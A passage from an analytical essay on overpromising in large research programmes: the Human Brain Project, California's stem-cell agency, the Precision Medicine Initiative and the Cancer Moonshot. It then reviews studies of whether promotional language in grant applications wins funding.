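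Modellers also need to know which neurons connect to which. The human brain has about 100 trillion connections, or synapses, and in 2013 nobody had mapped every synapse in even a mouse's brain. Markram said that when his team swapped the neurons in their model or moved them around, the individual connections changed but the overall pattern did not. He argued that modellers could therefore measure a sample, work out the rules, and use a computer to fill in the rest.

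This was a reasonable hypothesis, but there were good reasons to doubt it would be enough. A person's memories and skills probably depend on particular connections, which general rules would miss. Even a complete wiring diagram may not explain what an animal does. Prospect gave the example of the worm C. elegans. Scientists knew all the connections between its mere 302 nerve cells and still could not work out its behaviour from the diagram. The human brain also keeps changing its connections as people learn, so a modeller would need the rules for those changes too.

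A simulation also needs parameters, the numbers that go into its equations. If each synapse needed just one number for its strength, simulating a human brain would require 100 trillion of them. Storing those numbers would be easy, at about 400 terabytes, but nobody had any way to measure them in a living person.

Finally, modellers have to check the result against a real brain. With so many adjustable numbers, a model can give the right output for the wrong reasons. For example, a neuron may fire at about the same rate if the currents that excite it and those that inhibit it both double. Someone who recorded only the firing rate could not tell which version was correct, though the two versions might respond quite differently to a drug that blocks inhibition.

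The best argument for going ahead was that an incomplete simulation could still be useful. According to Pipa and colleagues, the proposal was to start with the mouse, compare each model with experiments, and use the mismatches to find out which data were missing. That is a sensible way to do research, but it gives no reason to expect a finished human brain in ten years or by any other particular date. Grace Lindsay, a neuroscientist quoted in Futurism's *This Attempt to Simulate the Human Brain Fell Amazingly Flat*, thought such a simulation should be possible once neuroscience is "finished", but difficult as a step towards that point.

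In 2015 scientists released a model of about 30,000 rodent neurons, less than 1 per cent of a mouse's brain. Others later used microscope images to produce a detailed map of one part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. The map has about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses, and a human brain has about 17,000 times as many neurons.

Simulation speed also remained a problem. Pipa and colleagues wrote in 2024 that supercomputers typically needed several minutes to simulate one second of activity in a large network. At five minutes per simulated second, one day of learning would take 300 days to simulate.

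The ten-year claim was an overpromise given what Markram knew in 2009. He had a proof of concept for only a tiny piece of rodent brain, and after 15 years of collecting the necessary measurements, he was better placed than almost anyone to see how many were missing. He hedged with the phrase "if we do succeed," but this did little to qualify his promise of a hologram.

### The open letter

The project began work in October 2013. Within a year, Markram and the two other members of its executive committee had cut much of the research on cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces perception, memory and thought. A network of 18 laboratories left as a result. In July 2014 critics published an open letter to the Commission threatening to boycott the project if nothing changed.

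More than 150 scientists signed at the start, and the total soon passed 800, according to Scientific American. PsyPost's *After years of conflict, huge project could help scientists decipher the brain* reports that the signatories objected to the project's "narrow" approach and accused its leaders of "substantial failures" in openness and governance. They asked for an independent review and an outside steering committee before the next round of funding.

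The dispute was partly about money. Markram told Scientific American that the project's branches had disagreed over funding, and that some neuroscientists "were not ready to be united under a single vision". The 18 laboratories certainly lost out from the decision. But most of the 800 signatories could not have been senior staff at those laboratories, and many scientists outside the project had doubted the simulation before the cognitive research was cut.

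The project's board agreed to mediation in the autumn of 2014. Wolfgang Marquardt, from the Jülich research centre in Germany, chaired a committee of 27 people from inside and outside the project. They published a 53-page report in March 2015, and all but two of them agreed with the critics on almost every point. They found the project "overly ambitious in relation to the simulation of the whole human brain" and in its claims about health. Jülich was a partner in the project, so any bias on the committee would probably have been in the project's favour.

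The mediators did not want to close the project. They fully supported its work on shared computing tools, and recommended that its leaders should

- set concrete goals that they could reach in the time available
- concentrate on fewer activities
- bring cognitive and systems neuroscience back into the core programme
- use part of the budget for open calls, so that outside researchers could join
- describe the project's mission clearly and faithfully.

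The last of these amounted to telling the leaders to stop overpromising. Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015) adds that the mediators criticised the concentration of power in a few leading scientists, especially Markram, and wanted the simulation divided into smaller pieces. Grant's *Human Brain Project Reviewed* reports that, earlier that month, a separate panel of Commission reviewers had asked for better decision-making.

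The board had already acted on the complaints about power. On 26 February 2015 it voted to disband the three-person executive committee, as Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project* (2015) reported, and the board's 22 members took over its decisions. Markram called the mediators' recommendations constructive. In Science|Business' *Europe's €1B Human Brain Project needs urgent reform, report says*, he said they would help the project become a permanent European research facility, "a CERN for the brain". But he soon stopped attending internal meetings and sent a representative instead.

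Zachary Mainen, one of the scientists behind the complaint, doubted that the new board would make much practical difference. He had some reason to, since the organisation was reforming itself. By September 2015, though, the project had run a funding call worth 10 per cent of its core budget for work connecting cognitive neuroscience with its other branches, according to FLAG-ERA's slides for its funders, *Human Brain Project Board Of funders* (2015).

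The reform also caused problems. Pipa and colleagues found that an abrupt change of research groups in 2016 disrupted the cognitive work the critics had wanted to protect, and that the project at first gave this work a smaller share of the budget. They thought the research improved once the new groups settled on four main topics. The project's senior management changed several more times between 2016 and 2020.

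### From six platforms to EBRAINS

In 2016 the project opened six computing platforms, in areas such as brain simulation, medical data and robotics. Katrin Amunts, a neuroscientist at Jülich who became its scientific research director, admits that they were "rather independent" at first. The subtitle of *The Human Brain Project*, an article by Amunts, Ebell and other members of the new leadership, described the project as creating a European research infrastructure. Over the following years the project's engineers developed common data standards and combined the platforms into EBRAINS.

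A researcher studying epilepsy, for example, can use EBRAINS to look up a brain region in a three-dimensional atlas, find data linked to that region, and load them into a simulation program. If the simulation is too large for an ordinary computer, the researcher can apply to run it on one of several European supercomputers. This was possible before EBRAINS, but the researcher would have had to find each item separately and convert it into a compatible format.

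Most of the simulations researchers run this way are much less detailed than the one Markram described. The Virtual Brain, one of the main programs, treats a large population of neurons as a single unit with average properties. This needs far less computing power, and researchers can fit the model to an individual's brain scans. But the model leaves out the cell-by-cell detail that was supposed to set the original simulation apart.

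### Delivered and abandoned

Pipa and colleagues finished their assessment in July 2024. Together with Scientific American, they give the following picture of what the project left behind:

| Area of work | Position at the end |
|---|---|
| Simulation of a whole human brain, cell by cell | Not achieved |
| Shared infrastructure | EBRAINS, with about 160 tools and 8,500 users from some 1,500 institutions |
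| Brain maps | An atlas of more than 200 brain areas, including some that were previously unknown |
| Treatment of brain disease | Personalised models for epilepsy surgery, in a trial of about 356 patients with no results yet |
| Sharing of hospital data | A platform that works but has had limited use |
| Brain-like computer chips | Two existing machines opened to outside users, and improved versions of both |
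| Robots with brain-like control | A simulation platform and a few demonstrations, poorly connected to the other work |

The assessors were enthusiastic overall, and wrote of a "transformative impact" on several fields. They noted that the project had exceeded nine of the 15 performance targets it had set itself. It did best on the targets that counted institutions using EBRAINS or adding data to it. These counts are decent evidence that neuroscientists wanted the infrastructure, but not that they understood the brain better.

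The assessors were more critical in the detailed chapters. They found that the early research on cognition had produced no major breakthroughs, and that the work on brain-inspired artificial intelligence was fragmented and had few direct applications. Some of the successes also owed a lot to earlier funding. Earlier projects had designed both of the brain-like machines, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, and the Human Brain Project mainly paid for the software that let other people use them.

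Participants disagreed about whether this justified the money. Yves Frégnac, a cognitive scientist and member of the project, said, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Fred Wolf, a physicist who left after signing the letter, had expected ten years of work to produce a conceptual breakthrough and did not see one. Both men judged the project by its ambition to understand the brain, which is fair because its leaders had promoted it that way.

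The project's defenders point to the tools it produced. John Ngai, who directs the American BRAIN Initiative, considered EBRAINS a valuable product of the change in direction. Similar platforms elsewhere are smaller. Viktor Jirsa, a neuroscientist on the project's board, said he could not have run the epilepsy trial without EBRAINS. The trial is testing whether a model of a patient's brain can help surgeons find where seizures begin, which could greatly benefit people whom drugs do not help. O'Leary doubted the original goal but thought the project had created lasting communities of scientists.

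These are real benefits, but nobody knows how many of them smaller grants would have produced. Smaller grants were least likely to produce a common infrastructure, because separate laboratories have little reason to agree on data standards or to maintain software for strangers. The epilepsy models are a weaker case for the original plan, because Pipa and colleagues called personalised modelling an "unforeseen" advance, though the project still deserves credit for pursuing it.

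The infrastructure also needs money every year. In March 2023 the Commission turned down an application for €38 million to keep EBRAINS running. It reopened the competition in June, and in January 2024 it launched a €38 million project to develop the services until 2026. The assessors expected EBRAINS to need private investment as well, and thought it should become easier to use.

### Repair or drift

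The written proposal is a better standard than the TED talk for judging whether EBRAINS was mission drift and how the money was used, because the Commission's evaluators chose between written proposals. People who believed the talk expected a simulated brain and got a research service instead. But the proposal included an infrastructure, which the project delivered, and an emulation with no set date. By that standard EBRAINS was mostly a correction, in which new leaders dropped a goal they could not reach and finished one that had been in the plan from the start.

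The Human Brain Project was supposed to explain the brain, but the 2014 decision to cut cognitive neuroscience moved it towards computer science. The mediators had to reverse that decision.

The proposal's wording made the project easier to repair. Markram's successors could say that its purpose had always been to build the infrastructure, and so could Markram, who compared it to CERN. They did not have to admit failure or ask the Commission for a new mandate. The wording also made the project easier to praise when it ended. Pipa and colleagues described its specific objective as building an infrastructure, so the lack of a simulated brain hardly counted against it.

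The ten-year claim mostly hindered the project. It publicly committed the first leaders to a target that many of their colleagues thought impossible, and this did lasting damage. Jorge Mejias, a neuroscientist who joined the project in 2019, said scepticism about it "kept dragging". Pipa and colleagues still found the field partly polarised in 2024. The claim did help critics by being specific enough to challenge, whereas a vaguer promise might have survived mediation unchanged.

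It is also unclear whether the project would have corrected itself without outside pressure. Its leaders changed course after hundreds of scientists threatened a boycott shortly before the Commission had to decide on the next round of funding. The threat worked because the project needed these scientists' cooperation to unite European neuroscience, and a programme less dependent on its critics could more easily have ignored them.

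Even after the reforms, some of the research had little to do with the infrastructure or the simulation. Pipa and colleagues mention studies of personality traits, the sense of smell, and mental decline in people with kidney disease. They thought these studies were timely and of interest to other scientists, but often could not see how the work benefited the project. David Hansel, a neuroscientist in Paris who was not involved, complained that the project had no list of reasonable questions and that its goal was basically "to understand the brain". A goal that broad would have made it hard for a manager to turn down almost any study of the brain.

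## Stem cells, precision medicine and the Cancer Moonshot

While the Human Brain Project's founders had to persuade expert evaluators with a written proposal, supporters of stem-cell research in California had to persuade voters. In November 2004, 59 per cent of voters approved Proposition 71, which allowed the state to borrow $3 billion and created the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM) to distribute the money as grants. Two later federal programmes, the Precision Medicine Initiative of 2015 and the Cancer Moonshot of 2016, began as announcements by President Obama and depended on Congress for funding.

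### What California's voters read in 2004

Stem cells can copy themselves and develop into more specialised cells. Pluripotent stem cells can become almost any tissue, and in 2004 scientists obtained them mainly from embryos a few days old. They hoped to grow replacements for cells lost to diseases such as Parkinson's and type 1 diabetes. In 2001, President George W. Bush had restricted federal funding for research on embryonic stem cells. According to BioEdge, Robert Klein, a property developer and investor, started the California campaign to get around the restriction.

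The official *Text of Proposed Laws* told voters that millions of people suffered from incurable conditions, including cancer, heart disease, Alzheimer's and "more than 70 other diseases and injuries". It said that about half of California's families had or would have a member with a condition that "could potentially be treated or cured with stem cell therapies". The wording on royalties was equally cautious, offering the state only an opportunity to benefit from them. But the text stated without qualification that the research "will significantly reduce state health care costs in the future". The plan was to borrow an average of $295 million a year for ten years, with no date given for a treatment.

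Supporters made bolder claims to the press, arguing that the research could help nearly every family in the state, as the Los Angeles Times' *$3-Billion Bond to Fund Stem Cell Research* reported. Researchers cautioned that their work was preliminary. In June 2004, supporters insisted that new revenue and patent royalties would easily repay the bond debt (Los Angeles Times, 2004).

There were good reasons for doubt at the time. The Los Angeles Times' *Benefits of Stem Cell Bond Issue in Question* quoted a warning from a 2002 National Academy of Sciences report that "stem cell research is in its infancy". The newspaper also noted that the University of California earned only $67 million in 2003 from all 900 of its patented inventions.

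The claim about cures is hard to fault as worded, because "could potentially" is not a promise. The claim about savings was an overpromise. In 2004, the only established stem-cell treatments were transplants of blood-forming cells, so nobody knew what future treatments would cost.

### The campaign's financial forecast

The campaign hired Laurence Baker, a health economist at Stanford, and Bruce Deal, a consultant, to estimate the measure's effect on the state budget. Baker and Deal (2004), in *Economic Impact Analysis*, compared the cost of the bonds with the state's possible gains over 35 years. Their two more cautious scenarios look like this, in millions of dollars:

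| | Limited success | Increased success |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes from the agency's own spending | 240 | 240 |
| Taxes from a larger biotechnology industry | 2,206 | 4,411 |
| Lower state health spending | 3,444 | 6,887 |
| Royalties | 537 | 1,073 |
| Total gain | 6,426 | 12,612 |
| Cost of the bonds, with interest | 5,355 | 5,355 |

The gain in the first row follows fairly directly from spending the money, and it covers less than 5 per cent of the cost. The other gains depend on how well the research goes. Baker and Deal assumed that new therapies would cut the state's costs for six conditions, including stroke, Alzheimer's disease and insulin-dependent diabetes, by 1 or 2 per cent, starting between the fifth and fifteenth years. They considered this modest, but nobody had shown that there would be any saving. Baker and Deal had not examined the science themselves, and they acknowledged that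 new therapies often increase health spending.

Without the health savings, the gains come to about $3 billion in the first scenario, a little over half the cost, and $5.7 billion in the second, barely enough to cover it. The campaign's own economists therefore gave little support to the claim that revenue and royalties would easily repay the debt. In a third scenario, Baker and Deal assumed that costs for the six conditions would fall by 10 per cent, in which case the state would gain seven and a half times what it spent.

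They also treated a dollar in 2039 as worth the same as a dollar in 2005. This had a modest effect because most of the costs, like the gains, came late. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the first scenario's ratio of gains to costs falls from 1.20 to roughly 1.12.

By the end of 2018, the fourteenth year, the state was expected to have saved at least $382 million on the six conditions and received $10 million to $19 million in royalties. But no therapy that CIRM had taken through trials was on the market. Income from inventions began only in 2017 and had reached about $350,000 by 2020, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 14* (2020).

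Royalties have since improved. CIRM's *Independent Auditor's Reports, Management's Discussion and Analysis, Basic Financial Statements* (2026) put the balance of its licensing and royalties fund at $16.8 million in June 2024. That is within the range Baker and Deal forecast for 2018, although the balance includes investment earnings. But CIRM received no licensing revenue in the year to June 2024 and only $125,000 the year before. Even the lower forecast was for the state to receive more than $500 million in royalties by 2039. Some income may also have gone uncollected, since CIRM's *FY 2022–2023 Performance Audit* found that its checks on whether grantees disclosed their inventions were "largely ad hoc".

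### A second vote and a first approval

CIRM had nearly run out of money by 2020, and its supporters asked voters for another $5.5 billion through Proposition 14. The state's voter guide printed arguments from both sides, with a warning that no official agency had checked them for accuracy. In the California Secretary of State's *Argument in Favor of Proposition 14*, supporters again claimed that nearly half of California's families could benefit, and that the measure "could save your life or the life of someone you love".

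Supporters could now point to results, but they described them generously. They cited 2,900 "medical discoveries" without explaining what counted as one. They also cited 92 "FDA-approved clinical trials". The Food and Drug Administration's permission to test a treatment on people is very different from its approval to sell one, and a hurried reader could easily have confused the two. Supporters put the cost at less than $5 per person a year, but the Legislative Analyst's estimate of $260 million a year comes to more than $6 for each Californian.

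The supporters' list of successes included approved treatments for two blood cancers, yet in March 2026 CIRM celebrated what it called its first approved therapy. The two claims are probably compatible, because the campaign seems to have counted drugs whose earlier research CIRM had partly funded, while CIRM later counted only a therapy it had helped through a clinical trial. The San Francisco Chronicle, as BioEdge quotes it, had written that state funds "helped support the research that led to two approved cancer drugs".

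Opponents argued that Proposition 71's predicted windfall had not appeared and that the state could not afford the bonds during an economic crisis. The new measure passed with 51 per cent of the vote, according to The Scientist's *Voters in California Extend Life of Stem Cell Funding Agency*. The margin was much narrower than in 2004, but the pandemic makes it hard to tell how much the earlier promises hurt the campaign.

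Kresladi, the therapy approved in 2026, treats severe leukocyte adhesion deficiency-I, a rare genetic disease in which a child's white blood cells cannot fight infections properly. As with Casgevy, the sickle cell treatment, doctors genetically alter the patient's own blood-forming stem cells. All nine children in the trial were alive a year later, according to CIRM's *First therapy funded by California taxpayer dollars is approved* (2026). CIRM paid $5.9 million for the Los Angeles site, which treated six of them. The developer, Rocket Pharmaceuticals, ran the trial, which also had sites in London and Madrid, so Kresladi might have reached patients without California's money, though perhaps later.

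This is an excellent result for the children, but a very small part of what the campaign had led voters to expect, which was help for half the families in California and lower health costs. Capitol Weekly's *CIRM gets first approval of a one-and-done gene therapy* estimates that only several hundred people in the world could use Kresladi, and that it will probably cost millions of dollars.

Counting only the one approval understates the return on CIRM's money. CIRM has supported 119 clinical trials, and some have helped patients even without leading to an approved product. About one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials reaches the market. If CIRM's projects do about as well, several more approvals should follow, though some trials test the same therapy and others have already failed.

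Voters have authorised $8.5 billion, or about $12 billion with interest. In June 2026 CIRM approved a research budget of $662 million for the coming year, its largest ever (CIRM, 2026). Capitol Weekly expects the money to run out within a few years, when CIRM would have to ask voters for more.

### From embryonic cells to gene therapy

The original reason for a state agency weakened quickly. In 2006 and 2007, scientists learned to turn ordinary adult cells into pluripotent ones, which reduced the need for embryos. In 2009 President Obama lifted most of Bush's restrictions on federal funding.

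The 2004 measure gave priority to research on pluripotent and progenitor cells, especially where federal money was lacking, but it also let CIRM fund other medical research if two-thirds of the scientific advisers present recommended a proposal as a "vital research opportunity". Proposition 14 broadened CIRM's mission to include mental health, personalised medicine and "aging as a pathology", according to the California Stem Cell Report, a newsletter by the journalist David Jensen. The proposition also reserved at least $1.5 billion for diseases of the brain and nervous system.

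In January 2026, CIRM set aside $100 million over two years for genetic therapies that work inside the body, without a stem cell transplant (CIRM, 2026). The programme is for rare diseases, which already account for about half of CIRM's clinical trial awards. The 2004 text mentioned rare diseases, but the campaign had won support by talking about common ones.

Some of CIRM's recent changes have made it more selective. In September 2026 its board rejected a $12 million trial of a treatment for Fanconi anaemia, a very rare disease, although reviewers had scored the proposal 90 out of 100. *New Era at the $12 Billion California Stem Cell Agency* (Jensen, 2026) quotes CIRM's staff as writing that a scientifically compelling trial does not necessarily justify funding.

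CIRM has moved away from its original emphasis on embryonic cells, largely as a sensible response to better science. Voters approved the broader mission in 2020, but the campaign still presented the measure mainly as a way to continue stem-cell research, which made them less likely to notice how broad the mission was.

### A million volunteers

President Obama announced the Precision Medicine Initiative in his State of the Union address in January 2015. He said it would "bring us closer to curing diseases like cancer and diabetes" and give Americans personalised information to keep them healthier. He set no deadline and did not say how much closer it would bring them. He asked Congress for $215 million for the first year. The largest share, $130 million, was for NIH to begin recruiting a million or more volunteers, and $70 million was for cancer genomics.

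The volunteer group became the All of Us Research Program. Participants answer surveys, share their medical records and give samples for DNA sequencing. Approved researchers can use the data after NIH has removed identifying details. All of Us accepts adults whatever their health, whereas Britain's 100,000 Genomes Project sequenced the genomes of patients with rare diseases or cancer. All of Us is therefore better suited to finding out why people become ill than to treating those who already are.

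NIH officials first hoped to recruit a million volunteers by about 2020, but the programme did not open nationally until May 2018, and the pandemic then interrupted clinic visits. NIH moved the target to 2026. By early 2025 about 850,000 people had joined, though many had not completed every step. The February 2025 data release covered about 633,000 people, 414,000 of them with whole genome sequences.

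A less publicised federal project, the Department of Veterans Affairs' Million Veteran Program, was already ahead. It began in 2011 and enrolled its millionth participant in November 2023. Recruiting through the department's own hospitals made the task easier, but the program's success suggests that a government can build a very large cohort without promising cures.

All of Us did better on its goal of diversity. Most earlier genetic studies had relied on people of European descent, so their findings often worked less well for others. More than three-quarters of All of Us participants belong to groups that medical research has tended to neglect, including older, poorer and rural people as well as ethnic minorities. In 2024 the programme's scientists reported finding more than 275 million previously undescribed genetic variants in about 245,000 genomes. Well over 10,000 researchers have registered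 to use the data.

The benefit to patients is much less certain. Since late 2022, All of Us participants have been able to learn whether they carry harmful variants in 59 genes linked to serious conditions such as hereditary breast cancer. Only a few per cent do, but some of them can take steps that may save their lives. Genes still predict most common diseases poorly, so the other participants learn little about their main health risks. There is no well-documented case of an approved treatment that came from the programme's data, which is unsurprising because researchers first received the genomes in March 2022.

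The initiative's cancer money helped to expand NCI-MATCH, a trial that the National Cancer Institute (NCI), part of NIH, was already preparing before Obama's announcement. Doctors tested tumours from nearly 6,000 patients, most of whom had run out of standard treatments, and looked for a drug to match each tumour's genetic changes. In seven of the first 27 pairings of a drug with a genetic change, the drug shrank enough tumours to meet the trial's standard for success. The results were useful for choosing drugs to study further, but most of the patients never received a matched drug through the trial.

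In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which set aside about $1.5 billion over ten years for precision medicine, in unequal yearly amounts. The total budget of NIH's All of Us programme reached $541 million in 2023, then fell to $357 million in 2024 and $153 million in 2025, a loss of nearly three-quarters before the programme had recruited its millionth volunteer. Most of the drop came from the Act's schedule, which reduced its contribution from $419 million in 2023 to $36 million in 2025, and Congress did not make up the difference.

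NIH has mostly built the large, varied and widely shared collection of health data it said it would, though several years late. But people who heard Obama promise progress towards cures could reasonably have expected the programme to have some effect on the treatment of diabetes within ten years, and there is little sign that it has.

### Ten years of cancer research in five

In his next State of the Union address, in January 2016, Obama put Vice President Joe Biden in charge of a new cancer programme. Biden's son Beau had died of brain cancer the previous year. "Let's make America the country that cures cancer once and for all," Obama said. As a claim about what the programme could achieve, this was an overpromise. Cancer is hundreds of different diseases, and doctors had no prospect of curing many of them.

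Biden's own aim was to make ten years' worth of progress in prevention, diagnosis and treatment in five. The aim had a deadline, 2021, but no measure of progress. The American cancer death rate is one possible measure, but an unfair one, because few laboratory discoveries can reach enough patients to affect it within five years. It fell by about 14 per cent in the ten years before 2016 and by about 6 per cent in the next five, less than half as much, so by this measure the programme did not speed up progress.

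The Cures Act gave the Moonshot $1.8 billion from 2017 to 2023. An expert panel had already chosen ten priorities, including immunotherapy, childhood cancers and better data sharing. NCI used the money for about 250 projects. The best known is probably the Human Tumor Atlas Network, whose scientists map how the cells in a tumour change as it grows, spreads or stops responding to drugs. These are respectable scientific results, but nobody can measure how many years of progress they represent.

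### Halving the death rate

As president, Biden relaunched the Moonshot in February 2022 with the much clearer goal of cutting the cancer death rate by at least half over 25 years. He also spoke of ending "cancer as we know it", but future researchers can check whether the numerical goal was met.

The Cancer Moonshot's goal concerns the age-adjusted death rate, which is the rate the country would have if the mix of ages in its population stayed the same. Adjusting for age is sensible because cancer mostly kills older people and Americans are living longer. The number of cancer deaths rose from about 598,000 in 2016 to 613,000 in 2023, while the age-adjusted rate fell from 155.8 to 141.8 per 100,000.

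NCI had set a similar target in the mid-1980s, when it aimed to halve the cancer death rate by 2000. By then the rate was only about 4 per cent lower than in 1980. It had risen until 1991, then fell by 28 per cent by 2016.

Halving the cancer death rate in 25 years requires an average fall of about 2.7 per cent a year, since 0.973²⁵ is about 0.5. In 2023 Meredith Shiels and colleagues at NCI calculated that the rate had fallen by 1.4 per cent a year from 2000 to 2015, and by 2.3 per cent a year from 2016 to 2019. If the faster pace continued for 25 years, the rate would drop by about 44 per cent. Biden's goal was therefore ambitious, but better supported by evidence than the promise of 1986. A future president could also come close to the target and credit the Moonshot with a decline that was already under way.

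The first Moonshot does not explain the faster decline that began at the same time, most of which came from lung cancer. American men started giving up smoking in large numbers in the 1960s, and their lung cancer death rate began to fall around 1990. Treatment then improved. Nadia Howlader and colleagues found in 2020 that deaths among men from the most common type of lung cancer had fallen by 6.3 per cent a year between 2013 and 2016, and they attributed much of this to new drugs aimed at particular mutations. Researchers had developed those drugs, and the first immunotherapies for lung cancer, before the Moonshot received any funding.

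Even a real effect would be very hard to detect. If the Moonshot made the cancer death rate fall by an extra 0.2 percentage points every year, the rate after five years would be about 1 per cent lower than otherwise, a difference of 1.4 deaths per 100,000 people. The official rate rose by 2.5 deaths per 100,000 between 2020 and 2021, probably in part because of the pandemic and new population estimates. Over 25 years the effect would grow to about 5 per cent, but by then smoking, obesity, screening and privately developed drugs would also have changed.

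Individual parts of the programme would be easier to test. Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, began paying in 2024 for staff who guide patients through cancer treatment, a change the Moonshot's leaders had promoted. Researchers could compare patients who had this help with similar patients who did not, and estimate how many deaths it prevented.

### How much of the Moonshot was new

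Critics complained that the Moonshot put a new name on existing work, and some of the funding is evidence for this. In 2016 the White House announced that NIH would immediately spend $195 million on new cancer activities. Congress had passed that year's budget in December 2015, before Obama announced the programme, so the money came from NIH's existing funds. The 2022 version relied more heavily on relabelling. The White House counted among its achievements a five-year, $1.1 billion round of funding for cancer registries, screening and prevention, although all three programmes dated from the 1990s or earlier.

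The $1.8 billion from the Cures Act, by contrast, was additional money for NCI, which had to account for it separately, and it paid for new networks. But the $300 million for 2017 was about 5 per cent of NCI's budget that year, a small increase given the promise to double the speed of progress. When the money ended in 2023, Biden asked Congress to renew it, but Congress did not.

The first version of the Moonshot was mainly a research programme, while the second also covered screening, smoking and access to care. This made the goal more realistic, because doctors can prevent many cancer deaths with methods they already have. But it also let officials count almost any cancer programme as part of the Moonshot, which made it harder to tell what the Moonshot itself had added. The White House effort ended when Biden left office in January 2025, with 22 of the goal's 25 years left.

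| | California's stem-cell agency | Precision Medicine Initiative | Cancer Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who provided the money | Voters, through state bonds | Congress, in yearly budgets and the Cures Act | Congress, mainly in the Cures Act |
| Amount | $8.5 billion, plus interest | Up to $541 million a year for All of Us | $1.8 billion for 2017–2023 |
| Payoff promise | Possible cures for 70 or more conditions, and lower health costs | Progress towards curing cancer and diabetes | Ten years of progress in five; later, half the death rate |
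| Deadline | None for cures | None for cures | 2021; later 2047 |
| Main results | One approved therapy and 119 trials | About 850,000 volunteers by early 2025 | About 250 research projects; effect on deaths unknown |
| Change of purpose | From embryonic stem cells to gene therapy and other fields | Little | From research to prevention and care as well |

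## Whether promotional language wins grants and costs trust

Scientists compete for most research money through written applications, not through presidential speeches or ballot measures. NIH alone receives tens of thousands of applications a year and funds about one in five. Researchers studying overpromising therefore have far more cases to compare than a handful of famous programmes. But wording is the easiest thing to compare, and an application can use strong wording without overpromising.

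### Promotional words in funded applications

Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022) made the largest count, in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*. They collected the abstracts of 901,717 projects that NIH and related agencies funded between 1985 and 2020. They looked only at adjectives, and found 1,888 whose frequency had changed significantly between the first year and the last. A linguist and a biomedical researcher from the team then read these words in sentences from 2020. They counted a use as promotional if the writer could have deleted the word, or swapped it for a more neutral one, without changing the information in the sentence. They kept the 139 adjectives for which more than 30 per cent of uses were promotional, including "novel", "critical", "unprecedented" and "transformative".

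Of these words, 130 became more common. In *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science*, Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) put the total at about 6,000 per million words in 1985 and 13,000 in 2020. An average abstract of about 395 words would therefore have gone from two or three promotional words to about five. The share of abstracts with at least one rose from 72 to 97 per cent.

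The total number of promotional words only slightly more than doubled, but *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes an increase of over 1,300 per cent. That figure is roughly the average of the percentage increases for the individual words, so rare words dominate it. "Sustainable", for example, occurred once in 1985 and rose by 25,157 per cent.

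Part of the increase is probably a change in fashion, since applicants used no more adjectives overall in 2020 than in 1985, and they used "important" and "major" less as "critical" and "key" spread. By 2020 "novel" appeared in 36 per cent of abstracts, and Millar and colleagues suggest that overuse was weakening its meaning to "new". NIH also asks reviewers to score a project's significance and innovation, so an applicant who calls a project innovative may be responding to those criteria.

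The list is also a crude measure of exaggeration. It includes "scientific", "careful" and "international", so a simple count includes neutral uses as well as promotional ones. *Hype or not?* (2025) describes an attempt to separate the two automatically, starting with 550 examples of words about novelty. Even a perfect separation would not identify overpromises, because a bold promise such as "We will cure type 1 diabetes by 2030" contains none of the 139 words, and a modest description such as "a careful, systematic study of an important enzyme" contains three.

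In *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications* (Millar, Batalo and Budgell, 2023), the same team examined 2.4 million journal abstracts from NIH-funded research and found that 133 of the same 139 words had become more common. They think scientists picked up the habit partly from writing grant applications. That is plausible, but a general change in how scientists write would produce the same pattern.

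There is better evidence that scientists write differently for funders. Wang and Sun (2026), in *Strategic decoupling between grant and publication language in AI and cancer research*, matched 400 funded grants from China and the United States with the most cited paper from each. They used a language model to score the abstracts from 1 to 10 for grand claims about national needs and benefits to society. Grants scored much higher than papers, and grants in artificial intelligence scored well above those in cancer immunology. The two fields had different funders in the American sample, which could explain some of the gap between them, but the gap also appeared in China, where one agency funded both.

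None of these counts can show that promotional words win money, because they leave out the losers. Suppose that 1,000 scientists apply and 200 win, and that 97 per cent of the winning abstracts contain a promotional word. What that implies depends entirely on the 800 rejected abstracts:

| Rejected abstracts with a promotional word | Success rate with such a word | Success rate without one |
|---|---|---|
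| 80% | 23% | 4% |
| 97% | 20% | 20% |
| 99% | 20% | 43% |

Millar and colleagues had no access to unsuccessful applications, and they acknowledged that they could not tell from successful ones alone whether promotional words helped a great deal, made no difference, or did harm.

### Funded and rejected applications compared

The Danish Novo Nordisk Foundation, one of the world's largest private funders of science, gave Peng and colleagues the full text of 13,520 applications from 2015 to 2022, of which it had funded 16.8 per cent. They also obtained 2,649 applications to NIH and 561 to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of non-medical research, all from one university. For each application, they calculated the percentage of words that were on the list of 139.

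They then estimated how this percentage was related to the odds of funding (the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing). They adjusted for the applicant's age, gender, publications, citations and previous grants, and for the amount requested, the readability of the text, and the year and type of grant. At the Danish foundation, one extra percentage point of promotional words was associated with 46 per cent higher odds. They found a similar link in the combined American sample, though with less certainty.

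A 46 per cent increase in odds is smaller than it may sound. In their model, an application with the median 1 per cent of promotional words had a 14.8 per cent chance of success, and one with 2 per cent would have had a chance of about 20 per cent. By their own estimate, nearly doubling the chance, from 11 to 21 per cent, takes about two more percentage points of promotional words, not the one they state. Few applicants differ by anywhere near that much. A more typical difference is 0.4 points, or about 11 words in an application of average length, which would raise the chance from 14.8 to about 17 per cent.

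The unadjusted differences are even smaller. Qiu and colleagues, largely the same team, looked only at medical applications. Promotional words made up 1.02 per cent of the funded applications to the Danish foundation and 0.98 per cent of the rejected ones, a difference of roughly one word in an application of about 2,800 words. For NIH the figures were 0.93 and 0.89 per cent. After adjustment, each additional percentage point of promotional words was associated with 47 per cent higher odds of funding at the foundation and 51 per cent higher odds at NIH. These results do not independently confirm the other study's, because both studies used the same funders over overlapping years. Qiu and colleagues also found that applicants' academic records and previous grants explained most of what their model could explain about who won.

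Even if the link is real, promotional words may not be what persuades reviewers. A scientist with an exciting project has more reason to call it exciting, and might have won with plainer language. Peng and colleagues found some support for this. Applications with more promotional words combined earlier research in more unusual ways, judging by the journals they cited together, and, when funded, led to papers in journals with higher average citations. They think this suggests that promotional language mostly reflects real merit.

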